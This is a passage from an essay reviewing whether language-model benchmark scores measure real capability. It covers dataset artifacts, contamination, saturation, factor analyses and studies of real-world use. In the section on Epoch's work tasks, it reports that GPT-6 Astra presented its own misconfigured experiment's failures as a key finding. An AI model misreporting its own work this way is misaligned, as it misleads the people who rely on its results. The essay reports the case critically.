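Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much these clues reveal about the correct labels. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to do the task. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

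Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI. That estimate is too high, because guessing among three labels gets a third of the items right. If artifacts reveal the answer for a share a of the items and the classifier guesses on the rest, its accuracy is a + (1 − a)/3 = 0.67, so a is about one half. The same calculation gives roughly 30% for MNLI.

They then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong, and retested three leading systems. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI's first test set, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Even 64.1% is nearly twice what guessing would achieve, so the systems had learned more than the giveaway words, though less than their overall scores implied.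 Deleting the easy items would not have solved the problem, because some of the clues are a legitimate part of the task. For example, "animal" often appears in entailed hypotheses, but inferring "animal" from "dog" is valid.

Other datasets had the same problem as these two. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues tried the same approach on ten inference datasets and, on most of them, beat the score from always guessing the most common label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) gives the number as six.

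A system can also read both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems predicted entailment whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI's training data has 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so training does little to steer a system away from it.

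McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. They trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best. All four did well on MNLI's own test, but on the HANS items where the shortcut fails, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT got 39% right on one type, where the correct answer was to reject the inference from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

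MNLI's test set could not reveal this weakness because its items came from the same process as the training data, so the shortcut worked there too. The weakness probably came more from the training data than from BERT, which could distinguish subjects from objects in other experiments. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data also made the failures less severe.

Later results are better but harder to interpret. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that when researchers removed the premises from MNLI's items, BERT and two newer systems, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored 35% to 36%, no better than always choosing the most common label. An older system still scored 45%. This suggests that the newer systems did not rely on the hypothesis alone, although BERT still failed HANS. The evidence is also limited because all the systems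 had trained on complete pairs, and a system might ignore a clue in the hypothesis when the premise is missing but use it when the premise is there.

Datasets have improved as well. ANLI, a newer inference benchmark, consists of items that people wrote to fool existing systems. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did no better than chance on ANLI but reached 69% accuracy on SNLI. Small training sets may explain part of the difference.

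*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) extends the same suspicion to much more capable models. It reports that models with strong results on established reasoning and language benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages, and argues that at least some of those benchmarks probably lack validity. The models may instead have struggled because the new tasks are harder. The paper's main argument is that models do form abstractions based on meaning, so it questions the benchmarks without denying that the models have real abilities.

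### Metrics that misjudge answers

A benchmark with good data can still fail if it scores the answers badly. For many years the standard example was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "The doctor did not approve the treatment", the translation "The doctor did approve the treatment" shares all six of its words and four of its five word pairs with the reference but reverses the meaning. "The physician rejected the therapy" is a reasonable translation but shares only the word "the". Such errors partly cancel out over a large test set, but not if one system paraphrases more than another.

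Exact match, the most common metric in Bean and colleagues' review, is just as sensitive to form. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier project that tested models on many of the same benchmarks. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which require a freely written answer to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' did not, so the likely cause is that models phrased their answers differently. The correlations are rough because the two projects had only three models in common, but the example shows how a ranking can change without any change in the models' abilities.

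One remedy is to have a language model grade the answers, which 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review do at least partly. Only 13.0% use human ratings. A model can recognise a correct paraphrase, but its grades also reflect its own biases. Desai and colleagues tested what makes two benchmarks rank models similarly, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a model as judge) predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. When they separated formats only into model-judged and all others, a shared subject had no positive effect.

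Many of the judged benchmarks in this sample are about refusal, so a regression can only partly separate the effects of subject and format. One case suggests that format itself affects rankings. A multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, but differently from the judged refusal tests.

### Contamination and wrong labels

Contamination raises scores when a model's training data includes the test, or something close to it. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, and consider contamination the likely reason. Other researchers have altered GSM8K-style problems in controlled ways and also found lower scores. Neither result proves that a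 model memorised the answers, since a model with a fragile method might also fail when the wording changes. In both cases, the original score overstated how well the model could solve such problems.

A subtler version of this problem can occur even if no model has seen the test items. If thousands of researchers keep whatever improves a benchmark score, the methods they end up with will suit that benchmark particularly well.

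Wrong labels usually lower an accurate model's score. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model that has memorised the answer key scores 100%. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may be a sign of contamination.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality issues in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. This is the most useful figure for how common such problems are among prominent benchmarks, because they chose most of the 60 from those that major developers use in their own reports. The issues include contamination, wrong answers and overlap between training and test data, but also ambiguity and unbalanced coverage of languages or groups of people. A single documented problem may affect only a few items, so a benchmark among the 40 may still be useful. The 40 are also older than the rest, at 51.5 months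 on average against 30.9, so researchers have had longer to find their faults.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, has both kinds of error. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly depend on whether the relevant code was in a model's training data. Scores can therefore be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of training exposure, and readers can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

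Contamination may distort estimates of progress more than rankings. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. If leaked questions help every developer's models to a similar degree, the ranking can stay the same while the apparent speed of improvement is wrong.

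### When the scores bunch together

Saturation is a different kind of failure, since it can happen even to a valid benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues placed nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied in the top two bands of their saturation index. They also tested some common beliefs about how to prevent saturation.

Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference to whether benchmarks became saturated, but only four benchmarks had secret tests, which is too few to settle the matter. Requiring open-ended answers instead of multiple choice also made no measurable difference. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected seemed to last longer. Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis, but the trend is modest and was not statistically significant on its own. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared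 with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

The other consistent predictor was the number of test items, with larger benchmarks being less saturated. This result is partly built into the index, because a larger test has less noise and the formula therefore gives it a lower saturation score for the same gap between systems. The advice to use larger tests is still sound, because they can detect smaller differences.

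Desai and colleagues found far less saturation by comparing the best model with the median one. Their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the best and median models scored about the same on only four of the 56 benchmarks. So a benchmark may be unable to separate the five best models and still clearly separate a strong model from a mediocre one. Such a benchmark could be good evidence that this month's leader and last month's are both much better than older systems, even though it would be poor evidence that one beats the other.

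### Scores that move together

Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly related, which we would not expect if most benchmarks measured little except their own quirks. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of its main benchmarks. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents and simulated professional work. Every pair was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79.

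Psychologists explain such patterns with latent factor models, in which a few unobserved quantities produce many observed scores. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its unobserved factors, L contains the "loadings", which express how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. If there is a single factor, two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on it, and all quantities are in standard units, then their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers start from the correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

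In Zhu's data, the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Kearns found almost the same figure, 72%, for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take the idea further by giving each model a single number, even if it has never taken the same tests as the others. They assume that

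score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they give WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

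On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which hardly separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and the same slope, it predicts 26% and 50%. An old, easy test and a new, hard one can therefore contribute to the same scale if enough models have scores on both. This allows capability estimates to keep rising after any one benchmark saturates.

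Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The capability estimates also correlated with a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, with an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale.

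Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. A single number therefore captures much of a model's performance, but not all of it. Zhu reached a similar conclusion by predicting scores on the four benchmarks of professional work from the other tests. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

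### What the correlations can't settle

These results count against the idea that rising scores come only from unrelated tricks. An artifact in one dataset can't explain why the same models also do well on eleven others. Consistent results from a dozen imperfect tests are much stronger evidence than a result from any one of them for the broad claim that newer models are better than older ones at many text-based tasks.

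But correlated scores can have a common cause without measuring the same ability. In a school with pupils aged from five to fifteen, reading ability, running speed and shoe size are correlated because all three increase with age. For language models, release date may play the role of age. It accounted for about half the variance in Zhu's main factor (R² = 0.505), and removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty around this drop includes zero.

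Researchers disagree about how to interpret the common factor. Ilić and Gignac, who found one in 591 models, called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, which predicts it with an R² of 0.474. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences the factors directly and reports that the dominant factor then splits into several smaller ones.

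His own results make this explanation less convincing. The dominant factor also broke up, in almost the same proportions, when he left size out and only replaced the straight-line relationship between factors and scores with an S-shaped one, so the shape of the curve seems to have made the difference. His model predicted 12 of the 19 held-out sets of questions better than an existing method, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. A factor that tracks size can also still reflect general ability, if larger models are better at everything because they have learned more. Zhu makes the same point about release dates, since newer models really have improved.

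Even a real general factor would not show that each test measures the ability it is named for. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure and found that "reasoning" tests agreed with "knowledge" tests about as well as tests within each group agreed with one another, so the data gave no reason to treat the two groups as measuring different abilities. A good score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore be decent evidence that a model is strong overall but poor evidence about its reasoning in particular. By contrast, tests of refusing harmful requests were clearly distinct from tests of refusing harmless ones.

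The clearest mismatch they found involves BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the models, accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. The other bias tests agree so poorly with one another that this comparison is weak evidence, but the content of the items also suggests that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a new model. A rising score would then look like progress on bias even if the models had only become better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

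## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real use

A flawed benchmark can still be useful if its scores predict how well models do elsewhere. Researchers can test this predictive validity by comparing scores with a later outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. For a language model, the criterion could be how many customers get a correct answer from a chatbot, or how many translations an editor accepts without changes.

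### Ranking, level and change

Whether a benchmark score is a good predictor of real use depends on what someone wants to know. A company might, for example, test three models on a benchmark and then use each to answer customers' enquiries.

| Model | Benchmark score | Enquiries resolved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 45% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

The benchmark ranks the models in the correct order, but its scores are a poor guide to how well any of them works, since model C scores 90% but fails half the customers. It also overstates the improvement from A to C, which is 30 points on the test and 10 in use.

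The company could correct for this. The rule "enquiries resolved = 20 + score/3" fits all three models, so the company could use it to predict the next model's performance from its score. But the rule works only while the relationship between scores and enquiries resolved stays the same. If a fourth model scores 95% because its training data included the test questions, the rule predicts that it will resolve 52% of enquiries, even if it is no better than C.

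Someone choosing between two models only needs the benchmark to rank them correctly. Alibaba's 2018 claim that machines had surpassed people at reading was about the level of performance. Most claims of progress are about change in performance, which is the hardest of the three to predict because the relationship between benchmark scores and performance in real use has to hold across several generations of models.

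### When people ask the questions

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have routinely reported their models' scores on it. In testing, a model usually receives the whole question and often must reply with a single letter. People using a chatbot, by contrast, rephrase questions, leave things out and ask for more. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 MMLU questions into conversations to see whether a model's score when working alone predicts how well people do with its help.

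The questions covered conceptual physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. The main study had 650 online workers, who earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers went straight to the chatbot, while others had to try each question themselves first.

Chang and colleagues asked each model every question 50 times in a format that required a one-letter answer and 50 times in one that allowed free text. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the one-letter scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, while the free-text scores differed by 10. So about half of the error came from the answer format, which benchmark makers can change without writing new questions.

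The rest of the error depended on the model. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, whereas people using Llama did no worse than Llama alone. As a result, the benchmark greatly exaggerated the difference between the models in use, though it ranked them correctly. GPT-4o's average lead was 25 points in the free-text test, but only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first.

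A model's accuracy on an individual question was also a poor guide to the accuracy of people using the model on that question, with a correlation of about 0.45. If the two accuracies had been the same, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with noise from the limited number of answers. This gap matters a lot to a person deciding which questions to trust the model with, but less for claims about a whole subject, where errors on single questions can cancel out.

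Only 34% of the conversations went as the benchmark assumes, with the user entering roughly the original question, getting an answer and submitting it. Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times on its own but that a person using the model got wrong. They had another copy of GPT-4o classify what the chatbot had told these people, so the percentages depend partly on its classifications.

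| What the chatbot told the person | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

Most of these people never received good advice. Often they had asked a related question but left out something essential, such as part of a maths problem.

Although the users left out information, a human tutor would notice and ask for it. If being good at answering questions includes that skill, MMLU leaves out part of the construct. If the claim is only that a model can solve a fully stated problem, the free-text score is good evidence and the users' omissions are irrelevant.

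The chatbots still helped a lot. Using one led workers who had first tried the question alone to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with a chatbot (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.54). People also caught some of the models' mistakes. Workers using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%. Workers using GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to catch, were more accurate than the model alone on 15% and less accurate on 57%.

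*ChatBench* tested only two models, which is too few to show how well MMLU ranks models in general, and both are now old. Newer models may be better at noticing that a question is incomplete. The workers also answered multiple-choice questions that someone else had chosen, so the study still measures performance on a test. It compares a model alone with a model helping a user, but it doesn't cover people's own questions or their own work.

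Running such a study for every new model would be expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate the users. On questions left out of this training, accuracy with the imitation users correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, compared with 0.49 and 0.61 for the plain free-text scores.

### Grading models on an organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using the method of Ho and colleagues. In October 2026, it also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items a model's work satisfies, and the rubric is written to the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026,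 *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would be happy to automate a task if a model scored 100% on it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also puts them close on the index, at 164 and 166 respectively. So in October, the two leaders' index scores were consistent with their results on the work.

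A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on the next versions of both models. The two roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

The October models already had different strengths, which a single score doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Fable 5.1's 167. Two models with the same average will perform differently in a job that relies more on one model's strengths. Many benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and in Epoch's October test the models did worse on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

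The 17-point difference is not a precise estimate, however. If the November round had about 11 tasks, like the October one, two tasks that one model did perfectly and the other failed completely would account for the whole difference (17 × 11 = 187 points in total). The tasks also come from a single employer whose business is studying AI.

Benchmarks are much better at distinguishing models that differ widely in capability. Ho and colleagues found a close link between their capability estimates and the length of the tasks that models can complete (an R² of 0.85), and it held for models they had left out when fitting it. Single benchmarks did worse. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were less accurate than assuming that every model was average. This supports combining tests instead of relying on one, but it is only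 indirect evidence about real work because the task lengths also come from tests.

### Why 65% can be worth very little

Epoch's results also show why it is hard to judge from a score how capable a model is. Hong and colleagues write that a 65% score "is still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have satisfied the easier rubric items and missed the ones that matter most. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, an error that would make the conclusion wrong even if most of the experiment was competent.

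A calculation shows how this affects estimates of change. If a model must get all ten steps of a job right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the job with probability p¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a benchmark tests single steps but a job requires many, an increase from 50% to 80% looks like a breakthrough and changes little for an employer, because the model still fails most jobs. An increase from 90% to 99% looks like a small gain on a nearly saturated test, yet the model goes from failing most jobs to completing most of them. Real steps are not independent, and people can repair a failed one, so the actual relationship between benchmark scores and completed jobs will be less extreme. But even a benchmark with flawless questions can overstate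 progress at one stage and understate it at another.

Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score will rise more slowly than the models improve.

### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is further from everyday language than question answering, but it leaves detailed records of what people produce. Two 2026 studies use such records to measure what happens when programmers start using language models.

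He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. The measure was merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer merged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

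Not all of that increase was due to AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not adopted yet, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Taken together, the estimates fairly clearly point to an increase, but its size is uncertain.

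The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise, but this is a crude measure of quality. Some defects may also have gone unnoticed, because the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

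He and colleagues could not tell whether three Claude models released during their study raised developers' output, although two of the models had looked like large advances on benchmarks and in independent evaluations. As a check on their estimates for each release, they also estimated the effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, when no new model appeared, and it was as large as the effects of the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use.

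*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared three generations of AI tools. Tools that suggest the next piece of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write and edit code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

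Much less of this increase reached anyone outside. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article by Eastwood from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in software releases. Comparing these figures with 180% is slightly unfair, because the third kind of tool cannot release software itself and the study did not estimate its effect on releases. But app stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has grown since early 2025, without a matching increase in downloads or reviews.

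Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, each is of limited use without more of the other. In a standard formula for this situation, with equal weights on AI's contribution A and human effort H, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

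where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with A = H = 1, so that Y = 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of AI would bring it no higher than 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, but the example shows how an enormous gain in writing code can lead to a modest gain in finished software.

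### Why output is also an imperfect criterion

Output is also an imperfect measure of what models can do, so these studies do not prove that benchmark scores exaggerate their abilities. Output can stay flat while models get much better if reviewers are the bottleneck, and it can rise without any change in the models as developers learn to use their tools.

Downloads are an even less direct measure of capability. They depend on whether people hear about an app and have time for another one, and the total time people spend on apps may hardly grow even if the new apps are much better. Pull request counts can instead overstate progress at a company that has made them a target, since employees can raise the count without doing anything more valuable. He and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it, but they say their checks do not measure the value of the added code.

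The gains also depend on the setting. The company gave its developers unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Among the earlier studies they review, controlled experiments on isolated tasks found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, while a field study of experienced open-source developers found that it made them 19% slower. A single benchmark score could not have predicted all of these results, because a model's effect depends on the work and on who is doing it.

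A weak link between benchmark scores and economic output is not enough to show that a benchmark is invalid. That conclusion also requires evidence that output responds to the ability being tested. An editor's verdict on a translation or a client's verdict on a finished piece of work is a better criterion, because it concerns what the model produced rather than what an organisation or market did with it.

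### Progress in work that people accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The index is itself a benchmark, but its score is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's, so an almost finished job earns no partial credit.

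When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Some of the gain may come from better software around the models, which the Center improved for the newer tests. Users benefit from such software too, which is a reason to credit the whole system and not just the model.

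The best result is more than six times as high as it was nine months earlier, but agents still fail on more than four fifths of the projects. Progress has been dramatic, yet the agents would still make poor freelancers. No one could have worked out either figure from a list of saturated benchmarks.

Evidence also comes from ordinary workplace use. The company studied by He and colleagues attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by April 2026, up from almost none in early 2025. Reviewers merged these as often as other pull requests, after adjusting for size, author and date. Reviewing had become more lenient and more automated, so this does not prove that the code was equally good. Still, leaked test questions or accidental clues in a dataset cannot explain why the company was putting the code into its products.

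The third premise therefore looks weak when applied to the claim that language models have become much more capable. That claim fits both the benchmarks and what people now get done with the models. The evidence is much weaker for claims that a model has reached a professional's level, or that it is better than a close rival at a particular job. Epoch's staff had to grade the work by hand to discover that two models with nearly the same index score were 17 points apart.

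## Overclaiming and underclaiming

People can describe the same benchmark score accurately or misleadingly. Overclaiming means asserting more than the evidence supports, and underclaiming means asserting that systems are less capable than the evidence shows. Both terms describe how well a claim fits the available evidence, so an overclaim can turn out to be true. A developer who announces after one good demonstration that a system translates well has overclaimed, even if later tests confirm the claim.

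Overclaiming is different from error, optimism and fraud. An error is a mistake in the result itself, such as a bug in the scoring code. Optimism is an expectation about what systems will do later. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, whereas people who overclaim often believe what they write and report their numbers honestly. Exaggerated claims in research papers are stronger or broader than the results behind them, but "rarely outright false", according to *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) notes that researchers generally overclaim about their own methods, while underclaiming often concerns existing methods.

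### Where a claim goes beyond its result

Each step in reasoning from a test score to a belief about the field is an opportunity to overclaim. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) give examples of how four common steps can fail.

| Step in the claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| From a dataset to the task | The accuracy of BART, a language model, on a question-answering dataset fell from 76% to below 2% on items whose question and answer had both been absent from its training data. |
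| From the task to a capability | Several question-answering systems chose answers from what they had stored about each candidate, without doing any reading. |
| From a few annotators to "humans" | The human score on MultiRC, one of the reading tests in SuperGLUE, comes from four people. |
| From English to language | The best systems beat the human score on SuperGLUE, which is in English, but were 8 points behind it on XTREME, which covers 12 language families. |

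Underclaiming can involve the same steps, starting from a bad score. Someone may generalize from a model's failure on one dataset to the whole task, or from one weak model to language models in general.

### A two-point lead

Suppose a paper reports that a new system scored 88% on a benchmark and an older one 86%, each on its own 500 test items, and concludes that "our model understands text better". The standard error of the difference is

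√[0.88 × 0.12/500 + 0.86 × 0.14/500] ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −2 to +6. The new system could therefore be two points worse than the old one or six points better. For a two-point lead to stand out from this noise, each system would need about 2,200 items.

Testing both systems on the same 500 items usually helps, because neither can get an easier set. If they disagree on 30 items and the new system is right on 20 of those, its lead is still two points, but the standard error falls to about 1.1 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to +4.1. This interval is much more informative, though it still barely includes zero.

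However, better statistics would not justify the words "understands" and "text". If the test consists of labelling pairs of English sentences, the results support a claim like this: "Our model labelled 88% of 500 English sentence pairs correctly. The older model labelled 86% of another 500 correctly, and the difference may be due to chance." Saying that the new model is no better than the old one would be an underclaim, since the data are also compatible with a six-point improvement.

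### The 2018 claim of human parity in translation

A well-known dispute about machine translation centred on the distinction between finding no difference and there being none. In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system's "translation quality is at human parity when compared to professional human translators". They considered two definitions of parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). Under the intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. They chose a statistical definition, under which a machine reaches parity if people's ratings of its translations do not differ significantly from their ratings of human translations of the same test set.

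Microsoft's researchers hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a translation that Microsoft had commissioned from professionals averaged 68.5. Each average came from at least 1,827 ratings.

Hassan and colleagues were careful to repeat the evaluation on different sentences, release their data and warn that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects. They also said that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. But their definition makes parity easier to reach with less data, as their own results illustrate. They also collected ratings of translations that people had made by correcting the output of Google Translate. In two rounds with about 600 ratings per translation, these did not differ significantly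 from the translation that professionals had written from scratch, so they met the definition of parity. When Hassan and colleagues combined three rounds, the corrected translations were significantly worse.

That August, two groups used the released data to re-examine the claim. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose the better of two translations, one by a professional and one by Microsoft's system. Some raters saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read. All raters judged both single sentences and whole articles. The table leaves out ties.

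| What the translators judged | Preferred the human translation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 of 189 | 46% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 of 178 | 58% |
| English quality, single sentences | 106 of 172 | 62% |
| English quality, whole articles | 99 of 143 | 69% |

The first row shows no significant difference, which agrees with Microsoft's result. The other three show a significant preference for the human translation. One article about a new app shows why context matters. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the problem.

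The preference on accuracy was modest, since raters still preferred the machine's output in 42% of the comparisons between whole articles. The raters were also few and often disagreed. But professionals judged the single sentences too, so the difference between the first two rows can't be due to replacing crowd workers with experts.

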